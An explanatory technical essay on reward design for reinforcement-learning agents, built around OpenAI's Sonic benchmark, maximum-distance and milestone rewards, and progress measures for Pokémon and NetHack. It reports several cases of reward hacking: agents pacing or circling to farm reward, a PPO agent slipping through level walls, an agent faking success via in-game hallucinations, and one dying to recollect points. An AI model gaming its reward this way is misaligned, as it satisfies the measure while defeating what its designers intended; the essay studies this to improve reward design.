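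JERK, one of the benchmark's baselines, is a scripted algorithm that ignores the screen and has a built-in retreat. It runs right for 100 steps at a time. If its total reward has not risen by the end, it runs left for 70 steps, jumping now and then, and tries again. It can therefore move away from a wall without having to learn that retreating is useful. But 70 steps is less than five seconds, so a single retreat would cover less than half the distance to the ramp in the example.

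### Penalising an agent for standing still

Another approach is to penalize the agent for waiting at the wall. *Sight Over Site* (2025) trains a robot to reach a point from which it can inspect an object. The robot earns reward when its straight-line distance to the point decreases and loses reward when it increases. The researchers added a penalty for staying within a small area for more than three steps in a row, and found it particularly effective in helping the robot escape when it got stuck.

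The penalty may help by forcing the agent to explore, but it does not make a long detour worth taking. In the Sonic example, an agent could avoid the penalty by moving back and forth within 10 units of the wall. This would lower its weighted average of position by at most 10, while the detour would lower it by 34. The penalty would have to cover a much wider area before the ramp became the better option.

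An agent that paces like this earns nothing from the loop, even if it seems to be farming, so there is no reward cycle to remove. *Think before Go* (2026) describes such behaviour in agents that must find the place shown in a picture. Their reward is the reduction in distance to the goal, minus a small penalty for each step. In ambiguous corridors or after a wrong turn, an agent can easily start turning left and right or going back and forth with almost no net progress.

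### Measuring position along the route

Both problems with the detour become smaller if the designer measures progress along the path the agent has to take. In the Sonic example, running left to the ramp would then count as moving forward. The agent would earn reward from the first step away from the wall, so it wouldn't have to accept a loss or search without guidance.

Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, made this change in a maze for a 25-centimetre walking robot. The exit is about 2 metres from the entrance, but the route winds through gaps at alternating ends of three walls and is about 4.8 metres long. They report that an agent rewarded based on straight-line distance walks towards the exit and presses against the nearest wall. They placed ten waypoints along the known route and rewarded progress from each to the next.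 In the simplified simulation used for training, the agent solved the maze in nearly every episode after about 800 of 2,000 rounds. They give no success rate for the straight-line reward and changed several parts of the reward, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Progress can also be measured by what the agent has accomplished rather than where it is. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) train language models on household and science tasks in text environments. A separate model estimates how far the agent has got through a list of milestones, such as finding a cup, picking it up and carrying it to the sink. The agent earns reward for changes in this estimate.

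Their method discounts the changes more heavily than potential-based shaping would, so that intermediate progress does not cancel out. This produces the same kind of weighted average that makes a Sonic agent stop at a wall, but here the weighting is intentional. An agent that loses progress and later regains it scores less than one that keeps it throughout. In all six combinations of model and environment they tested, this reward led to a higher success rate than rewarding the outcome alone, by an average of 5 percentage points.

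Penalising setbacks makes more sense here than in Sonic, because walking away from the sink to look for the cup does not undo a milestone, though dropping the cup might. A reward based on horizontal position penalises a necessary retreat in the same way as a mistake.

A better measure requires more knowledge of the level. Singh and Makhabel knew the solution to their single maze, Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated walkable distances from a complete map, and Zhao and colleagues drew up each list of milestones from a successful attempt at the task. For Sonic, someone would have to mark the route through each of 58 levels, many of which have more than one. A reward based on horizontal position needs only one number from the console's memory and the location of the finish line.

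## Rewarding the greatest distance reached so far

A designer can remove the penalty for backing away without mapping the level, by storing the furthest position the agent has reached in the current episode. This number is the record, m. The *maximum-distance reward* pays the agent only for the distance by which it beats the record:

```
when an episode starts:
    m = x
after each step:
    reward = max(0, x − m)
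    m = max(m, x)
```

Here x is the agent's current position. The order of the last two lines matters, because updating the record first would make every reward zero. If Sonic's record is 500 and he moves from 490 to 508, he earns 8 points instead of 18, and the record becomes 508.

Each reward equals the rise in the record, so without discounting the rewards add up to the final record minus the starting position. This total cannot exceed the length of the level, however long the episode lasts. As long as the agent stays behind the record, it earns zero reward whichever way it moves, so a loop there yields nothing at any discount factor. Going back is not penalized, though it takes time.

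The formula for the discounted return is the same as for the position-change reward, with the record in place of the position:

Σ γᵗ(mₜ₊₁ − mₜ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗmₜ₊₁ − x₀

The agent maximises a weighted average, over time, of the furthest point it has reached so far. While it retreats, its return is the same as if it had stayed at that point.

### The detour becomes worth taking

At the wall in the earlier example, Sonic needs 300 steps to go back to the ramp and return on the higher path. He then covers 200 units of new ground in 100 steps. With the position-change reward and γ = 0.99, this detour was worth about −34. With the maximum-distance reward, the first 300 steps earn nothing and only the new ground counts:

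2 × (γ³⁰⁰ + γ³⁰¹ + … + γ³⁹⁹) ≈ 6.2

Standing still is worth 0, so the agent should now take the detour. This holds at any discount factor above zero, because no step on the way has a negative reward.

However, 6.2 is small compared with the value of about 127 that the same ground would have if it lay directly ahead. If the detour took 450 steps before reaching new ground, like the slower trips through Labyrinth Zone, that ground would be worth only 1.4.

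If a detour has a small value, another action can easily be worth more. Suppose Sonic faced a pit instead of a wall, and a fatal jump might carry him 10 units further to the right. The jump would be worth nearly 10 and end the episode, so at γ = 0.99 the best policy would be to jump to his death. At γ = 0.999, the detour is worth 141 and the jump still about 10. The maximum-distance reward removes the loss from retreating, but an agent still has to be far-sighted to give much weight to the progress that follows a long retreat.

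### Four rewards on the same path

One example of how the maximum-distance reward differs from the alternatives is a character that repeatedly runs 10 units forward and 10 units back. An item at the far end is worth 5 points and refills before each visit.

| Reward | First lap, going out | First lap, coming back | Each later lap | Total after 100 laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +5 | 0 | +5 | 500 |
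| Change in position | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward movement only | +10 | 0 | +10 | 1,000 |
| Maximum distance | +10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Rewarding only forward movement is the mistake that sent the simulated bicycle in circles. The forward-only reward is max(0, x − previous x), whereas the maximum-distance reward is max(0, x − m). The two are identical on the first trip out, but the forward-only reward doesn't track the record, m, so it rewards the agent again for ground it has already covered.

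This loop can earn more than finishing a level. An agent that runs through a Sonic level at an even pace in 1,500 steps earns 6 points a step for distance, which comes to 9,667 points with the finishing bonus included. If the benchmark rewarded only forward movement, pacing back and forth for all 4,500 steps would earn about 13,500.

Discounting makes running straight ahead more attractive, but it doesn't help when the agent reaches a wall. At γ = 0.99, pacing in short laps at 2 units a step would be worth about 100 and the detour about 18, so the agent would have a strong reason to keep pacing.

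A designer can easily create the forward-only reward by accident. Stable-Retro's scenario files, as the Farama Foundation documents, let a designer set one coefficient for increases in a variable and another for decreases. Setting the second to zero for Sonic's position removes the penalty for backtracking, but it also lets the agent collect reward by moving back and forth. The file's built-in operations can compare a variable with its previous value or with a fixed number, but not with the highest value reached so far. To reward the greatest distance, the designer has to add a script or a *wrapper*, a layer of software between the game and the agent. Nichol and colleagues used a wrapper to give their agents this reward.

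A reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) has a similar fault. One version gives a simulated robot 2 points when it shortens both of two distances, 1 point when it shortens only one, and −1 otherwise. A robot that shortens both distances and then backs away gains a net point each time. Another version stores the shortest total distance so far and spreads 100 points over the distance the robot has to close. Moving away and back earns nothing under this version, and the total for closing the distance cannot exceed 100.

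Rewarding only new records doesn't prevent an agent from farming the score, because a score that only rises sets a new record on every lap. The Farama Foundation suggests rewarding the change in maximum score in some games, such as The Guardian Legend for the Nintendo Entertainment System, but only to correct errors in reading the digits.

### What the agent has to remember

The position-change reward depends only on the agent's previous and current positions. The maximum-distance reward also depends on the farthest position the agent has reached. If Sonic stands at position 500 and his record is 500, his next step to the right earns a reward. If he has come back from 900, he has to run 400 units to the right before he can earn anything, even though the screen may look exactly the same.

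Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, show what information is missing. They study goals that are not simply a sum of rewards, such as reaching the highest running total at any point in an episode. If each reward is a change in position, the highest running total is the greatest distance reached. Their method keeps track of a number h, which in this case is the agent's distance behind its record. When the position changes by Δ, the rule is

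reward = max(0, Δ − h)

new h = max(0, h − Δ)

An agent 30 units behind its record that moves 50 units forward earns 20 points, and h falls to 0. This is the same reward as in the pseudocode, written without m. Nägele and colleagues prove that if h is part of the state, a policy's expected sum of these rewards equals its expected greatest distance. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can then maximise that distance, and any guarantees they have still apply.

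The same construction works for other kinds of record. In a simulated Moon landing, Nägele and colleagues penalised a spacecraft for its highest speed during the flight. With PPO, which Nichol and colleagues had tested on Sonic, this penalty produced better compromises between landing well and limiting top speed than penalising the squared speed at every step.

Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, give an example in which the right choice depends on past rewards. An agent tries to maximise the largest single reward it receives in an episode, and it has already received 6. It can choose an action that gives a reward of 12 or 0, or one that gives 9 or 7, with equal probability in each case. The first action gives an average maximum of 9, because the agent keeps its 6 if it receives 0, while the second gives 8, so the agent should choose the first. If it had received nothing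 so far, the averages would be 6 and 8, and it should choose the second.

A platform level can create the same problem at a fork. One path goes up and to the right, earns reward immediately, and ends in a dead end at position 600. The other starts with a long drop that earns no reward but leads to the exit. An agent that has explored the dead end and returned should take the drop, since only ground beyond 600 will earn more reward. But if it sees only the current screen, it can't tell that it has already been to the dead end, and it may keep going back there without earning any reward.

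The simplest remedy is to give the agent its distance behind the record as an extra input. Another is to use a neural network with memory, which can learn to track where the agent has been. Nichol and colleagues used standard networks designed for Atari games and describe no extra input for the record. While an agent keeps moving right, its position and its record are the same, so there is no ambiguity. The ambiguity begins when the agent turns back, which is when this reward is supposed to help.

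Veviurko and colleagues change the learning algorithm instead of the reward. Their algorithms directly estimate the largest reward an agent will obtain, using the largest reward so far as an extra input. In their maze experiments, these performed better than the usual algorithms, which maximise the sum of rewards. Their approach lets a designer give higher rewards to better states without encouraging the agent to collect the lower ones repeatedly. Unlike a wrapper, however, it requires modifying the algorithm.

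### No guidance on the way back

Once the agent falls behind its record, a dense reward becomes sparse, because the agent earns nothing until it passes that record. During the 300-step detour, which lasts 20 seconds, Sonic receives no reward whether he heads for the ramp, returns to the wall or jumps on the spot. Nichol and colleagues note that their modified reward gives no information about when or how an agent should go backwards.

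The maximum-distance reward also removes some useful guidance. The position-change reward penalises Sonic for running to the ramp but rewards him for coming back. With the maximum-distance reward, the agent has to learn both halves of the trip from a reward that comes only at the end. An agent that wanders a long way back for no reason also gets no immediate reward for moving forward again.

*OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), a contestant's report on OpenAI's Sonic competition, describes an agent that got stuck after turning back. The agent, trained with Rainbow, one of OpenAI's baseline algorithms, easily passed the first few obstacles. It then turned left, failed to use a spring it needed to move forward again, and kept going left. It ended up pacing in the small area in front of two spiked balls it had crossed earlier.

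The contestant suggests that the agent had learned to avoid the spikes because hitting them could lower its score. The maximum-distance reward may also explain the pacing, if this agent was trained with it, as Nichol and colleagues' Rainbow agents were. Under that reward, the agent would earn nothing for moving between the start and the farthest point it had reached, so pacing there would be no worse in the short run than moving forward. A single video isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be.

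### Credit for ground the agent has given up

Under the maximum-distance reward, an agent keeps all its reward for reaching a point, even if it then goes back. Suppose Sonic reaches the middle of a level and wanders back to the quarter mark before time runs out. On the benchmark's scale, he gets 4,500 points under the maximum-distance reward and 2,250 under the position-change reward. An agent's official score is the position-change total, so its training score can be higher than its official one.

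JERK, the scripted baseline, avoids this by saving only the actions from each attempt up to the moment when its total reward was highest. When it replays them, it presses no buttons for the rest of the episode, so Sonic usually stays near the furthest point he reached.

With either reward, Sonic keeps everything he has earned if he dies at his furthest point. The two rewards differ only if he retreats before dying. A designer who wants the agent to value survival has to rely on the future reward it would miss by dying, or add a penalty for dying.

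Because the agent keeps its reward for ground it later abandons, the maximum-distance reward is also unsafe as a shaping reward. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends the theory of potential-based shaping to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, so the record, the greatest distance reached so far, can serve as Φ. To preserve the best policy, whatever remains after the terms cancel must not depend on the agent's choices. Without discounting, the remainder is the final record minus the starting position, and the final record depends on what the agent did. As in the earlier example of the exit and the pit, the agent may run past the real goal to collect more reward.

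The paper fixes this by subtracting all the added rewards at the last step, with each one scaled up to offset discounting. This restores the original best policy, but the deductions can be enormous. At γ = 0.99, a single point awarded 1,000 steps before the end requires a deduction of about 23,000 points. Like the standard shaping rule, the fix also leaves the agent with no goal if the added reward is its only reward. In Sonic, getting further is close enough to the real aim that designers can accept rewarding the agent for ground it later gives up.

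### Choosing what to measure

Horizontal position suits most Sonic levels, but in a level where the player climbs a tower, the designer could record the greatest height reached instead. The agent would then earn reward for the top of a jump even if it fell back without landing on anything higher. Updating the record only when the character is standing on something avoids this.

A winding level is harder to reward this way. If the route runs 1,000 units to the right, climbs to the next floor and runs 1,000 units back to the left, a record of horizontal position rewards only the first half, and the agent has to find its way through the second half without guidance. This is still better than the position-change reward, under which the agent would lose everything it had earned on the way back.

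Robotics researchers often measure distance to a goal. Their version of the reward is

max(smallest distance so far − current distance, 0)

*DexPBT* (2023) uses this form to train a robot arm with a hand. It rewards the hand for getting closer to an object than it has been so far in the current attempt and, once the robot has picked up the object, for bringing it closer to its target. *SimDuoReal* (2026) uses it to train a robot with two arms. These robots may have to move an object away from the target to get a better grip, just as Sonic has to back away from a wall.

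Straight-line distance to a goal has the same weakness as horizontal position if walls are in the way. The agent can set its record by pressing against a wall near the goal, and then earn nothing for most of the walk around it. Measuring the shortest walkable path, which *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) calls *geodesic distance*, avoids this problem.

Measuring geodesic distance requires a map, but only during training, because the agent doesn't use the reward afterwards. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) trains an agent to navigate with a reward for each reduction in this distance. When the researchers removed the distance term, the agent failed completely. The simulator MetaUrban also measures progress along a route instead of in a fixed direction on the screen. According to MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, it rewards changes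 in longitudinal position and subtracts 5 points if the vehicle leaves the route.

With a good measure of distance along the route, an agent rarely has to move away from the goal, so the record matters less. It can still help when the shortest route isn't the fastest. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* warns that an agent rewarded for each reduction in geodesic distance may never learn a longer but faster path. The paper gradually removes the distance reward during training, leaving a small penalty for each step and a large reward for arriving. With a record, the agent could leave the shortest path without losing reward for a temporary increase in distance.

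For a retro game, the designer can measure progress along a known path. A script by the GitHub user AurelianTactics does this for Sonic, rewarding the agent only for getting further along a trajectory through the level than before. Covering the full distance is worth 9,000 points, and finishing adds a bonus of up to 1,000 points that shrinks with time. The script limits the reward for any one step to about 400 points but still updates the furthest position reached in full. If Sonic skipped 10% of the level in one step, the agent would get about 400 points instead of 900 and could not get the other 500 later.

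Another option is to mark places along the way and reward the agent once for reaching each one. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) used this in a navigation task built from street-level panoramas. The agent could earn early rewards within 200 metres of the goal, but only once at each panorama and only while it was getting closer. The researchers added these limits to stop it from collecting early rewards around the goal, but they acknowledge that it could still earn slightly more by taking a longer path past more panoramas. Rewarding only the greatest distance reached avoids this problem, because a longer route to the same point earns no more.

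### When to reset the record

The record has to reset at the start of each episode. If it carried over, an agent that had once reached position 3,000 would earn nothing in later episodes until it got past 3,000.

A new level creates a similar problem within an episode. Many games restart the position counter at zero, so a record of 3,000 from the first level would block most of the reward in the second. The designer can reset the record when the level changes, or add the lengths of all completed levels to the current position.

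But a reset that the agent can trigger repeatedly creates a new reward cycle. If the character can walk back through the door to the previous level, the agent can enter, run forward, leave and be rewarded again for the same ground. Keeping a separate record for each level prevents this. Similarly, if an episode continues after a death and the record resets, the agent can die to earn reward for the same distance twice, much as the Road Runner agent died to collect points again. In the Sonic benchmark, losing a life ends the episode, so the agent can't repeat ground this way.

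*SimDuoReal* resets its distance record whenever the robot gets a new goal. It also keeps a record for making contact with the object, and resets that record when the two arms swap roles. Resets like these let the robot earn reward for each new stage of a task, but a designer should check that the robot cannot switch back and forth between stages to collect the same reward again.

Errors in reading the position also matter more when the reward is based on maximum distance. If the game briefly stores a position of 60,000 while it loads a new area, a position-change reward gives the agent a huge amount and subtracts it a moment later. A maximum-distance reward gives the same amount, never subtracts it, and then gives nothing for the rest of the level. The Farama Foundation warns that rewards based on variables other than the score are tricky to get right, and advises playing several levels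 to see whether the reward makes sense. For a maximum-distance reward, that test should include loading screens, doors, deaths and anything else that moves the character suddenly.

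## What the Sonic experiments showed

In a 2018 study, Nichol and colleagues trained their learning agents on the maximum-distance reward but scored them on the benchmark's official reward, which subtracts points when Sonic moves backward.

Each agent played each of the 11 test levels for a million steps, or about 18 hours, and kept learning as it played. Its score for a level was its average total reward per episode, including early episodes, so an agent that learned quickly scored higher than one that reached the same standard slowly. The "joint" agents had first trained on the other 47 levels. For comparison, four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour.

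The algorithms were PPO, JERK and Rainbow, which combines several improvements to Q-learning with a neural network.

| Player | Average over all episodes | At the end of testing |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK (scripted) | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Joint Rainbow | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| Joint PPO | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| People | 7,438 | |

The highest possible score is between 9,000 and 10,000. The best agent scored less than half as much as the human players, even though it had about 18 times as much playing time on each test level. Training on other levels first more than doubled PPO's average score. It raised Rainbow's average by 8% but made no difference to its final score.

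### A boost of unknown size

Nichol and colleagues write that rewarding maximum distance gave Rainbow "a sizable performance boost". They published no ablation, an experiment that changes only one component. Here, that would mean training Rainbow on the same levels with the position-change reward and comparing the scores.

Without that comparison, the size of the boost is unknown. PPO used the same reward, but the statement is only about Rainbow, so whether PPO also benefited is unclear.

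Results for individual levels would have helped explain the boost. If the gain came mostly from levels with long detours, the agents had probably learned to back away from obstacles. If the gain was similar on every level, the cause may have been simpler. For example, when an enemy or a spring throws Sonic backwards, the position-change reward penalises the agent even if it is playing well. Removing these penalties could make learning easier without teaching the agent to retreat.

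### Agents that still got stuck

Joint PPO ended training with a score of 1,338 on Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, the level with the long detour, and joint Rainbow ended with 1,421. These scores are equivalent to about 15% of the level's length. Unfamiliarity does not explain the low scores, because the level was one of the 47 used in joint training, which ran for hundreds of millions of steps across all the levels.

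Joint PPO did much better elsewhere. It averaged 5,084. It scored above 9,000 on nine training levels, which means it nearly always finished them, and below 2,000 on nine others.

Nichol and colleagues don't report where in Labyrinth Zone the agents stopped, so some other hazard may explain the low scores. But the scores are what one would expect if the agents never learned the detour. The maximum-distance reward doesn't penalize a long retreat, but with γ = 0.99 the reward for reaching the ground beyond it is heavily discounted, and the agent still has to find the detour by itself.

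The clearest sign of agents stopping at one obstacle comes from a test level, Hydrocity Zone, Act 1. Rainbow and joint Rainbow each had a final score of 867.2 there in all three runs. The official score depends on Sonic's position at the end of an episode, so he was probably blocked by the same obstacle each time, less than a tenth of the way through the level. These agents would have lost no reward by going back.

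Joint PPO got further on this level, ending at 2,822, and the human players averaged 7,146. On the next act of the same zone, a training level, joint PPO's two training runs ended thousands of points apart, so getting past an obstacle may depend partly on luck.

### JERK's built-in retreat

JERK, short for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge", follows a scripted rule for turning back instead of learning when to do so. It runs left for 70 steps whenever 100 steps to the right have brought no gain.

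After each attempt, JERK either explores again or replays the saved sequence of button presses with the best average result. It uses averages because the benchmark's random delays can change the result of the same presses. The chance of a replay starts at 25% and rises steadily to 100% after 750,000 of JERK's million steps, at which point it stops exploring.

This simple script scored higher than every learning agent on three of the 11 test levels:

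| Test level | JERK | PPO | Rainbow | Joint Rainbow | Joint PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocity, Act 1 | 2,613 | 623 | 886 | 865 | 1,250 |
| Metropolis, Act 3 | 2,624 | 1,008 | 1,178 | 1,341 | 1,410 |
| Star Light, Act 3 | 2,634 | 2,134 | 2,422 | 1,814 | 1,445 |
| Lava Reef, Act 1 | 267 | 886 | 2,624 | 2,754 | 2,409 |

JERK's retreat may explain its lead on Hydrocity. The level has a door that opens when the player jumps on a button. An agent that keeps pushing against the door will never open it, but one that runs back and jumps may land on the button by accident. Nichol and colleagues do not say whether this door stopped the learning agents.

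They think JERK did better than PPO overall because it has perfect memory and an exploration strategy tailored to the game. The retreat is part of that strategy, but they did not test JERK without it. Memory alone could explain much of the lead, since JERK can repeat a lucky attempt immediately, while a neural network usually needs many similar successes to learn from. But a fixed script can do very badly on a level that doesn't suit it. On Lava Reef, JERK scored about a tenth as much as Rainbow.

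A fixed retreat can also become a loop. *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* describes JERK repeating the same retreat at a spring, going back and forth until the episode ended. Lengthening the runs to the right from 100 steps to 150 or 200 did not help. JERK got past the spring only after it was given a new move, a rolling attack. The loop earned nothing, so it was not reward farming.

### The Retro Contest

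OpenAI invited others to improve on these results in its Retro Contest, which ran from April to June 2018. According to OpenAI, 923 teams registered and 229 submitted solutions. During the contest, a leaderboard showed each team its scores and a video of its agent on five levels. Teams could tune their agents to those levels, so OpenAI judged the top ten teams on 11 new levels made by skilled level designers.

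The winning team, Dharmaraja, scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000. OpenAI's joint PPO scored 4,070 on the contest's levels, so Dharmaraja led it by 622 points, or about 15%. Joint PPO's other score, 3,128, came from different levels and isn't directly comparable.

Dharmaraja also used joint PPO, but its agent saw the screen in colour, could use more button combinations and earned an extra reward for reaching new screens. The team identified new screens with a perceptual hash, a short code computed from a picture. The code stays much the same if the picture changes only slightly.

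Adding a reward for new screens could shorten the long stretches without reward that remain under the maximum-distance reward. In the earlier example of the wall and the ramp, Sonic earns nothing for 300 steps while he goes back to the ramp and returns along the higher path. If he also earned reward for screens he had not yet seen in the episode, he would start earning it as soon as he climbed onto the higher path, after about 150 steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 22% of its value after 150 steps but only 5% after 300. The first half of the detour would still earn nothing, because Sonic has already seen that part of the level.

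The contest results do not show whether the extra reward worked this way. OpenAI did not test Dharmaraja's three changes separately, and the next two teams scored nearly as high without any reported change to the reward. The team called mistake scored 4,446 with a modified Rainbow, 948 points above OpenAI's version, mainly by tuning its settings and adding a layer to the network. Aborg, a one-person team, scored 4,430 with joint PPO, tuned settings and extra training levels from other Sonic games. Dharmaraja's lead over both teams was smaller than mistake's 948-point gain.

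Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How We Won OpenAI's Retro Contest*, a condensed account of the winning entry, mentions the reward for new positions only in a later stage of training on individual levels, along with a reward for coins and a penalty for dying. It says the team submitted the model from before this stage because it was unsure how well a later model would cope with new levels. The submitted network may therefore have learned the training levels without the reward for new positions, although the team could still have used that reward when the agent practised on the test levels.

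The same account includes code that removes the penalty for backtracking. The code keeps a running total of the ground Sonic has lost and gives no reward until he has made it up. This is almost the same as the maximum-distance reward, so the winning team seems to have kept that approach and added its reward for new screens.

### The policy that slipped through walls

OpenAI used PPO to train the agent that slipped through a level's walls to get further right. It gave this as an example of how particular reward functions can lead to odd behaviour, but did not name the level or say how many points the agent gained.

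A progress reward limits how much an agent can earn, but it doesn't depend on how the agent made that progress. Both the position-change reward and the maximum-distance reward give as many points for passing through a wall as for finding the way around it.

Slipping through walls may be harder to spot than farming. An agent that farms points usually has a high score but little progress, so a researcher who measures both will notice the mismatch. When an agent slips through walls, its reward and progress rise together, as they would in skilled play. OpenAI found the behavior odd because of what it saw on the screen.

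A designer could penalise the agent for leaving the intended route, but would first have to map the route. Whether the exploit is a fault depends on the purpose of the exercise. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, often use tricks that its designers never anticipated. They agree on criteria for a run, such as whether it may use glitches (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026, *SpeedrunBench*), but the Sonic reward contains no such rule.

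### Later work on these levels

A year after the contest, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that agents could do well on the Sonic training levels without seeing the obstacles. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, they showed that an agent's choices depended heavily on the scoreboard and timer. They then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, close to joint PPO's average in 2018.

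This works because a level has the same layout every time, so the elapsed time indicates roughly where Sonic should be. An agent could even memorise when to turn left on a familiar level, which would get it through one detour without teaching it what to do at an unfamiliar wall. A good score on a training level is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to backtrack.

When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average scores on the 11 test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of neural network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These scores are much lower than most of the 2018 scores because the agents had no practice on the test levels. The agents also started from various points in each level, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

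OpenAI had planned a second contest for later in 2018, but by December it had built a new benchmark, the platform game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the Sonic benchmark as its most direct inspiration. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) made CoinRun the first in a varied collection of games. Both papers continued the work on how well agents cope with new levels, but neither continued the comparison between rewards for progress in Sonic.

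General-purpose language models can now play some games that require far more planning than the 2018 agents could manage. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours, using $571 of tokens, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* in Tom's Hardware.

In SpeedrunBench, Fujinuma and colleagues tested language models on nine games, including several platform games. In one version of the test, the model writes out every button press for a complete run, sees the result and revises the list, usually 200 times. If a run fails to reach the goal, the software reports the greatest progress it made. The maximum-distance reward uses the same measure, but here the model uses it to edit a plan, not for training. The best results were on a level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, where models came within 18% of the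 human record time.

The models also had trouble abandoning a poor route. Given a slow run of 9,498 frames that reached the goal, seven models improved it by less than 12%. When planning the same level from scratch, five of six models finished it 3.8 to 4.9 times faster than they had when improving the slow run. Making small changes to a working route kept them near a local optimum. A Sonic agent that makes only small changes to running right can get stuck at a wall in the same way.

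Current models would probably get much further in Labyrinth Zone than the agents of 2018, but Sonic is not one of the nine games. Even a high score there would not measure how much the maximum-distance reward helps, because these models already know, without the reward, that a platform game has an exit to reach.

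## Breaking loops where progress has no single direction

Early in Pokémon Red, a role-playing game for the Game Boy, the player walks north from Pallet Town to Viridian City, picks up a parcel, and has to carry it back south before the road beyond Viridian opens. A reward for moving north would penalise the delivery, and a reward for reaching a new furthest point north would give nothing for it. NetHack has the same problem on a larger scale, because the player has to go down more than 50 levels to fetch an amulet and then climb back out with it.

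### Milestones that pay once

A milestone reward pays a fixed amount the first time a chosen event happens in an episode. For the parcel, a designer might pay 10 points for picking it up and 10 for delivering it. The software remembers which milestones the agent has reached:

```
when an episode starts:
    reached = empty set
after each step:
    reward = 0
    for each milestone the agent has just achieved:
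        if it is not in reached:
            reward = reward + its value
            add it to reached
```

The agent can never collect more than the sum of the milestone values, however long the episode lasts. If it drops a key and picks it up again, it earns nothing the second time.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, give an example of what can happen without this rule. They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write reward functions for agents in small grid puzzles. The functions could store information during an episode, so they could have rewarded each event only once. But one function for DoorKey, a puzzle with a key, a door and a goal, gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle in only about 5% of episodes.

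Circling could earn the agent about as much reward as reaching the goal, or more. In the smallest circle, the agent turns after every step, so half of its actions earn reward. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, circling this way forever is worth about 1.0 point, and a wider circle with fewer turns is worth more. Reaching the goal earns at most 1 point and ends the episode.

Wang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus avoids this accumulation but can still change which path the agent prefers. Suppose reaching a goal earns 10 points. The direct route takes 20 steps, and a longer route takes 60 steps and passes a chest after 30. With γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 8.2 and the longer one 5.5. If the designer adds a 4-point bonus for opening the chest, the longer route is worth 8.4, so the agent prefers it. Without discounting, even the smallest bonus would make the longer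 route better.

This is harmless if the agent needs what is in the chest. If it doesn't, the designer has made the best route three times as long, even though there is no loop. Large sets of milestones and bonuses make such side effects hard to foresee. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes an earlier Pokémon Red agent whose reward had more than 25 components. The agent beat the first two gym leaders, the game's main opponents, but some badly tuned rewards encouraged it to repeat easy battles for experience or skip events it needed.

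Milestones also leave gaps between rewards. After picking up the parcel, the agent earns nothing until it delivers it. If the walk takes 200 steps, a 10-point reward for the delivery is worth 1.3 points at the start of the walk with γ = 0.99 and 8.2 with γ = 0.999. The designer can add milestones along the way, but each one requires more knowledge of the game.

A milestone can still create a reward cycle if the software doesn't record that it has already been rewarded. PokeRL's reward table lists 10 points for "transitioning to a new map" and, separately, 5 points for entering a map for the first time in an episode. The separate bonus for first visits suggests that the 10-point bonus applies to every change of map. If so, an agent could earn 10 points each time it used the stairs in the player's house.

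The software also has to recognise the event correctly. The collection by Dharna and colleagues includes an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a game to fake success. Rewarding an event only once limits what an agent can gain from such a trick, but if the event is winning the game, a single false detection still earns the reward for winning.

### Progress scales for NetHack

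Milestones can also replace the score when measuring agents. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six games in *BALROG*. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they counted how many of 22 achievements a model reached, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and finding a diamond. Collecting more wood doesn't raise the count, although the player needs wood to build things. The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* similarly measures progress in text adventures by labelled checkpoints.

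For NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues built a scale from records of human games. They rejected the game's score because people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million, so the score is a poor measure of how close a player is to winning. For each dungeon level and each experience level, which measures how strong the character has become, they calculated how often people who reached it went on to win. The agent's progress is the higher of the two probabilities for the highest dungeon and experience levels it reaches. The start of the game counts as 0% and winning as 100%.

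Like the maximum-distance reward, this scale uses record highs, so an agent keeps its progress when it climbs back up. Camping near the entrance can still raise progress, because killing monsters raises the experience level. But each new level takes more experience than the last, and the number of levels is limited, so camping can't raise progress indefinitely, as it can the score.

The scale would be riskier as a reward. People who reach dungeon level 10 have usually collected good equipment on the way, which raises their chance of winning. An agent trained to raise its score on the scale could run down the stairs unprepared, get credit for the depth and die soon after. It would also get no credit for carrying the amulet back up until it won.

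Researchers have mostly used the scale for measurement. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, some agents trained on the score chose one basic action at a time, while others could call ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. Over the same number of training updates, agents limited to skills gained 7.2 times as much depth as those limited to basic actions. Training on the score can therefore produce real progress, at least among agents that start near the top of the dungeon. The score includes a reward for depth, and an agent that can barely survive the first level may have to improve at the same things to raise either measure.

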